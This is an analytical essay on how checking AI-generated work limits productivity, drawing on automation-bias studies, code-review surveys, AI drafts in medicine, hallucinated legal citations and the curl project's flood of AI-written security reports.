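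People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. If code review works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as coding agents make fewer of them. They would still miss fewer errors in total. At these miss rates, reviewers would miss 35 errors if 500 of 1,000 changes contained one, and three if only ten did.

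Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

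An AI reviewer could have the same effect on a colleague who sees its verdict first. In the LeadDev survey, 74 percent of respondents said a person always or usually verified the problems that an AI review tool flagged. Verifying those problems can catch false alarms but not errors that the tool missed, and the students with an aid did much worse when the aid missed an error.

People are more likely to overtrust automation when they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. Those whose system had been consistently reliable noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system had been more erratic. When supervision was their only task, people detected failures well regardless of how consistent the system had been. Giving reviewers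 more time might therefore reduce automation bias, provided they don't fill it with other work.

These experiments used dials, pictures and gauges, and spotting a wrong reading is easier than understanding someone else's code. Still, their results fit some professional work, where clinicians have sent patients faulty AI drafts they were supposed to check. Experience may not protect reviewers either. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions do not prevent it.

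Personal responsibility seems to help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Many code reviewers may not feel that pressure. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent of respondents named the person who had requested the change, and only 14 percent named the person who had approved it.

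## Why reviewing capacity is slow to grow

A reviewer has to know a program well before she can judge a change to it, even if she has enough time and expects to be held responsible for the result. Much of that knowledge comes from working on the program, so a company cannot add reviewing capacity as quickly as it can start more coding agents.

### What a reviewer has to know

For the change that makes calendar reminders adjust when a user travels, any competent programmer could check that the code converts nine o'clock in London to the right hour in Tokyo. But the reviewer also has to know the surrounding system, because a nightly job that emails summaries to users might read the same stored times and now send some summaries a day late. She has to know what the change is meant to do, since a reminder to take a pill at nine should probably go off at nine local time, but a reminder for a call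 with the London office should stay on London time. She also has to know the alternatives, such as a conversion routine that a colleague wrote last year and the agent failed to find.

A comparison of old and new lines shows little of the surrounding system, and larger changes affect more of that system. Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes how reviewers at the software company Salesforce used to get by with local context, reading one file at a time. With AI, the company's code volume grew by about 30 percent, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines.

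*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how reviewers are coping. It draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company that gives its staff wide access to AI. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but caused another in how people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix. Another interviewee works in a repository of more than 22,000 projects, where an AI system may never find the project that already handles the problem it is trying to solve.

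Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads. The survey went to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code, and 9 percent gave usable answers, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented. Most questions about what had changed since AI arrived went to only about 240 to 320 respondents.

### Why hiring takes time to help

Suppose four people know a company's billing code and each spends five hours a week reviewing changes to it. The company hires a fifth, who needs a combined four hours a week of their time for 12 weeks while she learns the code. If those hours come out of review, the team reviews for 16 hours a week instead of 20 and loses 48 hours in all. Once she starts reviewing for five hours a week, it takes almost ten more weeks to make up the loss, so the team is behind for about five months after she is hired. If the company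 hired two people at once, the team's reviewing hours would fall by 40 percent before they rose.

Using GitHub data on individual developers' productivity, the economists Weber and Bloesch find evidence of this kind of congestion in onboarding. In their model, this congestion alone makes firms' investment in research and development build up gradually after a shock. They were studying investment, so their work supports the general point about slow hiring but includes no estimate for reviewers. A team could avoid the initial loss by taking the training hours from coding time, which should be easier when agents write more of the code.

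Firms do seem to prefer reviewers who already know the code. Woodruff, in his account of Chen and Stratton's revised paper, reports that such reviewers did 82.8 percent of reviews. He adds that 17.2 percent "would have been reviews by someone selected at random". The two numbers add up to exactly 100, so 17.2 percent may just be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. In that case there is no baseline for comparison, which matters because on a team of five where everyone works on everything, most reviewers would know the code even if they were chosen at random. Read literally, though, the quotation might mean that a randomly chosen colleague would have known the code 17.2 percent of the time, which would make the actual reviewers almost five times as likely to know it.

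Woodruff concludes that reviewing capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system, and that a company can't simply buy more. That is plausible, but the figure leaves out anyone who could review the code but doesn't. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data did find more reviewers, though not quite enough to match the growth in pull requests. If the workforce stayed constant, the estimates to March 2026 imply about 8 percent more pull requests per reviewer, not counting extra rounds of correction.

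People can also spend more time reviewing. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week, roughly two to three times the average in Google's older logs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey relied on people's own estimates and left out anyone who had not commented recently. Still, a company can reassign hours within weeks, much faster than it can teach someone the code.

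Public projects on GitHub seem to have adapted fairly quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of AI agents' merged pull requests had received no human review, but by early 2026 the share was close to the 14 percent for human-written ones. Some of this review required no additional people, because 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests had no reviewer other than the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding share for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent.

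A company would need less new reviewing capacity if AI wrote code that was easier to approve. Chen and Stratton think better AI code could remove much of the bottleneck over time, according to Infobae, but their data up to March 2026 did not yet show this improvement.

### The causes that practitioners name

The 3,100 documents that Agarwal and colleagues studied give several reasons why review has trouble keeping up. The most common starting point is that a team's reviewing capacity grows only with the number of reviewers, while AI multiplies what each developer can produce. Other writers blame the code, which they say looks polished even when it is wrong, and often nobody can explain why it works as it does. Others say that reviewing tires them more than writing code, or that they learn less from reviewing than they used to.

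These documents are good evidence of what programmers believe, and they suggest causes that researchers could test, but they can't show how common or strong each cause is. The sample comes from Reddit threads and web articles from 2025 and 2026, which overrepresent early adopters and people with something to sell. A language model selected the relevant documents and labelled their contents, and AI may have written some of them. People also repeat each other online, so a hundred articles with the same complaint could have a single origin.

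The survey by Newman and colleagues allows a rough check:

| Cause that practitioners name | Related answers in the survey |
|---|---|
| Heavy loads make reviewers read less closely | 47% more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 19% less often |
| Reviewing wears people out | 56% felt more drained by review than before, 24% disagreed |
| Polished code hides mistakes | 40% saw subtly incorrect code more often, 26% less often |
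| AI-written code arrives without its reasons | 31% more often lacked the author's reasoning they needed, 33% less often |
| Review teaches people less | 50% found it less valuable for learning new approaches, 28% disagreed |

The survey answers give some support to four of the five complaints, but show no clear change for the fifth, missing reasoning. The two sources are not fully independent, because the survey respondents probably read some of the same blogs.

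### More design questions at the review stage

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 percent of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

Reviewing capacity grows slowly partly because authors now consult their colleagues later. Forty-four percent of respondents said that authors discussed the design with them less in advance than they used to, and 20 percent disagreed. When code took a week to write, a late objection to its design wasted a week. An agent's draft takes little effort to replace, so an author can sensibly build something first and ask afterwards. But the reviewer may then have to read several files to find out that the whole approach is wrong, when she could have said so in five minutes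 if the author had described the plan.

Some interviewees welcomed the shift because if AI finds the small mistakes first, reviewers can spend their time on questions where their experience is worth more. This would increase reviewing capacity if small mistakes used to take up much of their time and the changes stayed the same size. But 60 percent of respondents said they received overly large changes more often, and only 13 percent said less often. Design questions also tend to go to the people who know the system best, who are the hardest for a company to add.

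### Authors who cannot explain their changes

A reviewer doesn't need to know everything about a change if the author does. She can ask why a timeout is 30 seconds, and a good answer saves her an hour of reading. If the author submitted an agent's work without understanding it, the reviewer has to work out the answer herself.

About a quarter of the survey respondents said authors could not explain or justify a change at least half the time. Forty-nine percent said this happened more often than before AI, and 26 percent said it happened less often. Respondents also more often spent extra time on poorly explained changes. One interviewee described coaching an author's agent through the author, who passed comments back and forth without taking responsibility for the result.

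Reviewers also get less help from knowing a colleague's habits. One interviewee said every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

Written descriptions have improved, though. Forty-seven percent of respondents said descriptions lacked the necessary context less often than before, while 20 percent said they lacked it more often. An AI system can write a neat summary of any change, which may be why there was no clear increase in how often respondents lacked the reasoning they needed, even though more authors struggled to explain themselves. Interviewees complained that these summaries often omitted why the author had made the change.

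The interviewees were generally more negative than the survey respondents. They described authors who repeated mistakes and ignored comments, while respondents said on balance that both problems had become less frequent. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees may have been more negative because they were senior and had heavy review loads. If so, the survey averages understate the pressure on the reviewers who are hardest to replace.

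### Whether AI use erodes the skill of reviewing

Many practitioners fear that AI will also shrink the supply of future reviewers. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues built from these practitioners' writing, people learn to review by writing code, reading other people's code closely and getting detailed comments on their own. When a team is overloaded, its members read less code closely and get fewer detailed comments, and agents write much of the code. Its reviewers then improve more slowly, which makes the next overload worse.

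Some of the conditions for this loop are present. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 percent said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19 percent disagreed. One interviewee called himself "just a pass through back to these LLMs". But respondents were divided on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code, with 43 percent agreeing and 38 percent disagreeing.

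Some of the practitioners also say that reading AI-written code has taught them to spot subtle bugs. Engineers who move from coding to reviewing, as in Chen and Stratton's data, get less practice writing code and more practice reviewing it, and both build reviewing skill. Their skill could therefore improve or decline, probably depending on whether the extra reviewing involves close reading.

These complaints often mix together how well someone understands a particular program and how good she is at judging code in general, but experiments can separate the two. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, which measured understanding, students who had used an agent knew less about their own code. This is direct evidence that a developer can finish a program without learning how it works, and it fits the reviewers' complaint about authors who can't explain their changes.

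The trial is much weaker evidence that AI erodes the skill of reviewing, because the students were beginners by professional standards, they worked on one small program, and nobody asked them to find errors in someone else's code. A developer who has lost track of one program can reread it, but someone who never learned to reason about code would struggle with every program.

A direct test would randomly assign junior developers to work with or without agents for a year. Both groups would then work without AI to review the same unfamiliar changes, some with planted errors. If the agent group missed more errors, that would support the practitioners' fear. The most relevant evidence would come from people who started their careers after AI arrived, but they made up only 8 percent of Newman and colleagues' respondents, too few to show whether they build the same knowledge of the code as their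 older colleagues did.

### Whether AI explanations can replace familiarity

AI might also make familiarity less important. If a system can explain the billing code to someone from another team in ten minutes, that person could review a change to it, and the company would gain reviewing capacity without hiring or training anyone.

In the survey, 79 percent of those asked said they already used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Interviewees asked it for summaries, line-by-line walkthroughs and answers to specific questions, more often when the code was unfamiliar or the change was large. Seventy-eight percent of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent thought it had lowered it. Sixty-eight percent said AI had made them faster, and 11 percent said it had made them slower.

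These are impressions, which proved unreliable in METR's first trial. Respondents who used AI for review also found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of pull requests than other respondents did, probably because overloaded reviewers have more reason to turn to AI. Explanations may still help, but this result suggests that they haven't removed the shortage.

AI explanations probably help reviewers most with understanding what the code does. An AI system can trace which functions call the reminder code and list every place that reads the stored times. But it has no access to the London office's request last spring for fixed times unless someone wrote it down. About a third of survey respondents said that AI review lacked unwritten knowledge of the project at least half the time. Forty-six percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying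 on AI.

The gain therefore depends on whether AI helps a reviewer who doesn't know the code catch errors she would otherwise miss. If AI cuts her time per change from an hour to 40 minutes, she can review 50 percent more changes in the same time. But if she misses the nightly email job with or without AI, she only reaches the wrong decision faster. A good experiment would measure how long reviewers take on unfamiliar code and how many serious errors they catch, with and without AI explanations.

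### What reviewers found useful

Newman and colleagues asked which measures had helped with review. The answers favour giving reviewers better material over adding more reviewers:

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
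| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |

Assuming respondents chose among measures they had encountered, about seven in ten of those who had seen authors explain their intent put it in their top two, compared with just over a third for more people or hours. Training had the highest share, but few people had seen it, and anyone who had seen only two measures would have named both. The answers describe what people found helpful, and nobody measured whether reviewers caught more errors.

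Extra time was more popular when the question was about reviewers' own habits, where setting aside more time for review tied for first with being selective about what to read closely. The survey doesn't show why, but an extra hour from someone who knows the code probably helps more than an hour from someone who doesn't.

Reviewing only a smaller part of the code ranked almost as high. A specialist reviews faster and catches more, so this raises capacity immediately. But if everyone specialises, fewer people know each part, and the team has nobody to take over when a specialist leaves.

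Documentation has the opposite effect, because it spreads knowledge that would otherwise stay with a few people. It takes time to write, and one interviewee found that agents applied recorded decisions more strictly than the team had intended. Still, if good documents halved the new billing reviewer's training to six weeks, the team would give up 24 hours of review instead of 48, and recover them about 11 weeks after she started instead of 22.

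## Checking AI-written text and analysis at work

A programmer can run a change before approving it, and automated tests often expose errors she would miss by reading. A doctor who approves a letter or a lawyer who signs a brief has no such tests. Outside software, people therefore depend more on careful reading, and an error they miss may go unnoticed for months or forever.

### Replies to patients

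Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. Some health systems now have a language model draft the replies. The clinician can edit the draft and send it, or write her own.

These drafts have saved little time so far. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians at UC San Diego who had drafts with colleagues who did not. Drafts were associated with 21.8 percent more reading time and 17.9 percent longer replies, but no significant change in reply time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. They used a fifth of the drafts on average. Their reading and writing times did not change,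 but they reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

Other clinics have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few drafts, edited nearly all of those, and saved time only in some places, though many felt less burdened. The relief may be real, since correcting a draft can be less tiring than writing one. But it is poor evidence that clinicians could answer more patients, because the developers in METR's study also felt faster when they were slower.

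A New York University study found that AI drafts saved about 20 seconds, or 7 percent, per reply to patient portal messages, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. That implies a reply takes a little under five minutes without AI. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing the drafts might cancel out the gain.

The low rate of use can explain why the savings are so small. Suppose a reply takes five minutes to write by hand. A clinician reads every draft for 30 seconds, uses one in five, and edits each of those for another 90 seconds. Each draft she uses saves three minutes, which averages 36 seconds per message. Reading the drafts she rejects takes an average of 24 seconds per message, so she saves a net 12 seconds, or 4 percent. If she could use half the drafts, she would save 75 seconds per message.

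In an analysis presented in 2026, a team led by Dartmouth researchers examined more than 146,000 patient portal conversations and concluded that AI-drafted replies do not consistently reduce clinicians' work and may sometimes add to it (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*).

Clinicians also miss errors in the drafts they check. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians answer 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, with an AI draft for each message and a planted error in four of the drafts. Physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15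 participants failed to deal properly with each error, so no single draft accounts for the result.

The experiment was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients they know. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which is probably a higher share than in a working clinic. People tend to miss a larger proportion of errors when errors are rare, so doctors could do worse in practice.

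Good writing can make errors harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study that compared ten GPT-3.5 replies with ten by doctors. Health professionals rated the AI replies higher for empathy and readability, but found no significant difference in accuracy. If a patient asks what to take for a sore knee, a draft might kindly and clearly recommend ibuprofen. The advice looks fine unless the doctor remembers or looks up that this patient takes a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen dangerous.

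A coding agent can add to the number of changes that need review, but AI-drafted replies to patients don't add to the number of patients who need an answer. Checking the drafts therefore uses up the time that drafting was meant to save, rather than creating a growing queue.

### Notes of medical visits

AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the medical note, seem to save somewhat more time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to use one of two commercial scribes or none for two months. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on each note than those without a scribe, while those using Microsoft's DAX had no significant saving. These times include editing, so they fairly measure the saving that remains after a physician has checked the draft. Physicians also reported that the notes occasionally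 contained errors that mattered clinically.

Checking an AI-written draft takes much longer than generating it. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, reports that one system drafted the note for a 15-minute visit in about a minute, while clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Few studies measure the editing burden, so it is hard to say whether newer tools have reduced it.

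Review does catch many errors. In notes made by speech recognition, it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*. But speech recognition transcribes speech word for word, and a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. An AI scribe summarises a conversation, so its mistakes can read well.

Omissions are especially hard to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. For example, an AI-drafted note might leave out a patient's remark, made on her way out, that her chest feels tight on the stairs. The doctor may remember the remark when editing the note straight away, but may have forgotten it when editing 20 notes that evening. A colleague who wasn't in the room would need a recording to find the omission.

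### Citations to court decisions

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions. When a language model writes the citations, it can invent a case, attribute a made-up quotation to a real judge, or cite a real case for something the court never decided.

An invented case is the easiest error to catch. A lawyer can type the citation into a legal database and learn within a minute whether the case exists. She can check a quotation by searching the text of the decision. Even if both are genuine, she still has to read the decision to learn whether it supports her argument. She must separate what the court decided from remarks it made in passing, and judge whether the facts were similar enough, which two good lawyers may disagree about. If a brief has 30 citations, and a search takes one minute while a proper reading takes 20, she can confirm in half an hour that all the cases exist,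 but needs ten hours to confirm that she has used them correctly.

A partial check can mislead. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for the wrong proposition will pass a database search, and may also pass a quick skim if it concerns a related area of law.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the Delaware judge Will (2026) describes a lawyer who fixed the easy errors in a brief and left the harder ones. He filed the brief, which he had revised with AI, on 22 January, and five days later the opposing lawyers reported invented citations and quotations. He blamed a paralegal's check and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited one decision for the idea that fiduciaries, people who must act in another's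 interest, almost always share the financial interests of the organisations they serve. That decision concerned someone's use of company money for personal benefit and contained no such idea. The lawyer still insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

In November a court fined a Richards Layton attorney $2,500 for a mistake involving AI but did not sanction his firm (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*).

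Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of such cases. It stood at 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He includes false quotations and misdescribed cases as well as invented citations, but he cannot include errors that no court noticed.

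The apparent fall in new cases may be due to delays in finding them. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. These total 1,390, leaving 944 from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin has apparently found more than 200 older decisions since then, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. A 16 percent increase would bring the third quarter up to the present figure for the second.

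Charlotin credits the fall mostly to better AI models. That is plausible, because UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports on an analysis, not peer reviewed at the time, in which the newest language models almost never made up a source.

Subtler errors may not be falling as fast. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent were misrepresentations of real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, since an opponent or judge is much more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist. Even legal research tools that look up real documents before answering gave hallucinated answers 17 to 33 percent of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law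 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

An error that is easy to catch can still get through if nobody checks. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose temporary order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, misidentified the parties, and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI, and the judge said the draft should never have become public. A few minutes with the case file would have exposed most of these errors. In October 2026 the appeals court took the case away from the judge.

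The difficulty of checking also depends on who does it. LawDistrict found that 60 percent of the American cases involved people without a lawyer. A search that takes a lawyer one minute may be much harder for someone who has no subscription to a legal database and doesn't know that AI can invent a case.

### Documents passed between colleagues

There is less evidence about office work than about medicine or law, and most of it is self-reported. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) used interviews to study more than 20 large companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where the companies used generative AI, workers did less of a task themselves and more supervision of the result. Some of this supervision was skilled, such as interpreting information and finding the cause of a problem, and some was tedious reading of AI output. The interviews are good evidence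 that checking has become a larger part of these jobs, but they don't show whether it limits how much the companies get done.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) makes the stronger claim that evaluating text has replaced producing it as the main constraint on office work. The essay draws on history, philosophy and neuroscience to give a reason to expect a bottleneck, but does little to test whether one exists.

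The best-known numbers concern "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to supply the substance. Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and these recipients estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, and at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

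The $9 million figure comes from multiplying survey answers (10,000 × 41 percent × $186 × 12), so it is no more reliable than those answers. Respondents had to guess which work came from an AI system, and they were more likely to suspect AI when the work was bad. They also had to remember how long they spent dealing with it. There is no reason to think office workers estimate this time better than METR's developers estimated their own.

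Even accurate answers would not measure the net time lost. Colleagues sent each other empty memos before AI, and the survey has no earlier period for comparison. It also leaves out any time the sender saved. If a manager saves three hours on a report and two colleagues lose an hour each, the company still gains an hour, though the colleagues have reason to be annoyed. One of the survey's sponsors, BetterUp, sells coaching to companies and benefits if they worry about how their staff use AI.

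In the later JetBrains survey, respondents who had handled suspected AI material said it took them 1.6 hours a week, or about seven hours a month. At about $27 an hour, that time would cost the same $186, so the two surveys imply similar costs. The JetBrains survey has most of the same weaknesses. A more reliable study would give people reports to finish, some drafted with AI and some not, without telling them which were which, and time both the drafting and the finishing.

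### What makes an output cheap to check

These examples differ in whether there is a known right answer, how hard it is for the checker to get to the source, whether errors are visible in the text itself, and how soon anyone learns of a mistake.

| What someone has to check | Known right answer | Path to the source | Do errors show? | When a missed error surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited case exists | Yes | One search | Not without the search | Often within days, if an opponent looks |
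| Whether a real case supports the argument | Often debatable | Reading the decision | Rarely | When an opponent reads it, or never |
| A reply to a patient | Usually | The medical record | Rarely | Weeks later, or never |
| The note of a visit | What happened in the room | Memory, or a recording | Wrong words sometimes, omissions rarely | At a later visit, or never |
| A memo on whether to enter a new market | No | Many sources, some unwritten | Rarely | Months or years later |

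An output can be easy to check without having all four. An invented citation looks exactly like a real one, but searching for it takes so little time that this hardly matters. A misheard word in a dictated note can't be checked against a source unless someone kept the recording, but the reader can often see that the sentence is wrong.

Finding the source is the easiest of these to speed up. Langham (2026) describes a law firm that, after a court caught its AI errors, began requiring a copy of the decision behind every quotation, so the person checking the brief has it at hand. Hua proposes software that links each claim in a document to its evidence, and an AI scribe could similarly link each line of a note to the moment in the recording. Such links make it quicker to check what is on the page, but they don't help a reviewer find the remark about chest pain that the scribe left out, because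 the note has no line to link to it.

Quick feedback also helps by teaching people where to look. The lawyer in Delaware learned of his errors in five days because the other side had a strong reason to read his brief closely. A doctor whose faulty reply does no immediate harm may never hear of it and so keep trusting similar drafts. A clinic could create its own feedback by having a second doctor check a random sample of the replies sent each week. That would take some reviewing time, but it would show the clinic how many errors its doctors miss, which few employers know.

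As AI models improve, each remaining error may take longer to find. Suppose a draft brief with 30 citations contains three invented cases and two misread ones. A half-hour search finds the three invented cases, which works out to ten minutes per error. If a newer model invents nothing and misreads only one case, the brief is much better, but the same search finds nothing, and the lawyer may have to spend ten hours reading decisions to find the one mistake. She might reasonably spend two hours reading only the six decisions her argument depends on and accept some risk on the rest.

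## Open submissions and who pays for checking

A lawyer who has AI draft her brief saves the writing time and does the checking herself, so she can go back to writing by hand if the checking takes too long. The volunteers who maintain free software don't have that choice when strangers send them AI-written work, because the strangers save the time while the volunteers do the checking. Scientific conferences and preprint sites have the same problem, since they also take work from people they don't know.

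### Why senders have little reason to hold back

Suppose a report of a security flaw takes 2 minutes to make with AI and 60 minutes to check, and one report in 20 is useful. For each useful report, the senders spend 40 minutes and the recipients spend 20 hours checking. If each report took a day to write by hand, the senders would spend 20 days writing for each useful one, and most would send only reports they were fairly sure of. The effort of writing used to discourage people from sending many weak reports.

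A reward makes careless sending more attractive. If a report has a chance p of earning a reward R and takes g dollars' worth of the sender's time, sending it pays when

pR > g.

This condition leaves out the time spent checking because someone other than the sender does it. With a reward of $1,000, a sender with one chance in 500 expects $2 for two minutes' work, or $60 an hour. The recipients would spend 500 hours for each useful report. Workslop similarly shifts work onto recipients inside companies, but they can at least complain to a manager they share with the sender.

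Recipients can have more work even when the reports get better. If the useful share rises to one in four while the number of reports goes from 20 to 100 a week, finding each useful report takes only 4 hours of checking, but total checking time rises from 20 hours a week to 100. The recipients also have 25 real problems to fix each week instead of one.

A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the checking, so it has a reason to stop when checking costs too much. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which a $315 AI scan of a large program produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all, at 30 minutes each, would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. A company in this position could check only the 1,000 findings rated as severe, for about $36,000, or run a stricter scan, but an outside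 sender saves nothing by being stricter because the recipient pays for the checking.

### Security reports to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, regularly publishes figures on its security reports.

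The curl project began a bug bounty in 2019 to pay people for finding security flaws. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws by July 2025, or about $1,100 each. By then about two reports were arriving each week. About 20 percent were "AI slop", and only about 5 percent of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine flaws. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At the 5 percent rate, that is 30 to 240 hours per genuine flaw. Some members might have had only three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take up all their time for the week.

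Stenberg tried several ways to discourage these reports before he ended the bounty, according to LWN, a free software news site. He asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked better, but not well enough. In January 2026 he announced the end of the bounty, mainly to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. On 1 February curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the platform it had used to receive them.

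When the project returned to HackerOne in March, the invented reports had almost disappeared. But Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports now came about twice as often as in 2025, and that 15 to 16 percent were genuine vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before AI. Ending the bounty was probably not the main cause of the change. Stenberg, quoted in *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, credits better AI tools, since many other projects saw the same change and HackerOne had done little that could explain it. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used free programs, agreed with him.

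The number of useful reports curl received clearly increased. When it received two reports a week and 5 percent identified genuine flaws, it learned of about one genuine flaw every ten weeks. By spring 2026 it was receiving about one report a day, and 15.5 percent identified genuine flaws, or about one a week. Reports had risen 3.5-fold and genuine flaws roughly tenfold.

The work per report probably rose too. The team can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function in minutes, but for a real bug someone has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report, and says better reports take longer. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw, so the team has to recognise duplicates. For each genuine flaw, someone must also write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public advisory (Stenberg,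 2026, *The pressure*). In May this work took up almost all of Stenberg's days, and he was worried about his colleagues' health.

Some of this work can wait, so the curl team accepted no security reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) had announced the break in *curl summer of bliss*. The team got some rest, but reports soon resumed. By 9 October, it had 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of that date.

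### When a correct report is still not worth much

On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS Scanner, a service by the AI company Anthropic that scans free software, and which curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
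| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 identified a real problem. They were less useful than accurate, since no user had ever run into most of the problems. The team had also become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so the 11 percent here is not directly comparable with the 15 to 16 percent in spring. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, eleven of the problems were still unresolved.

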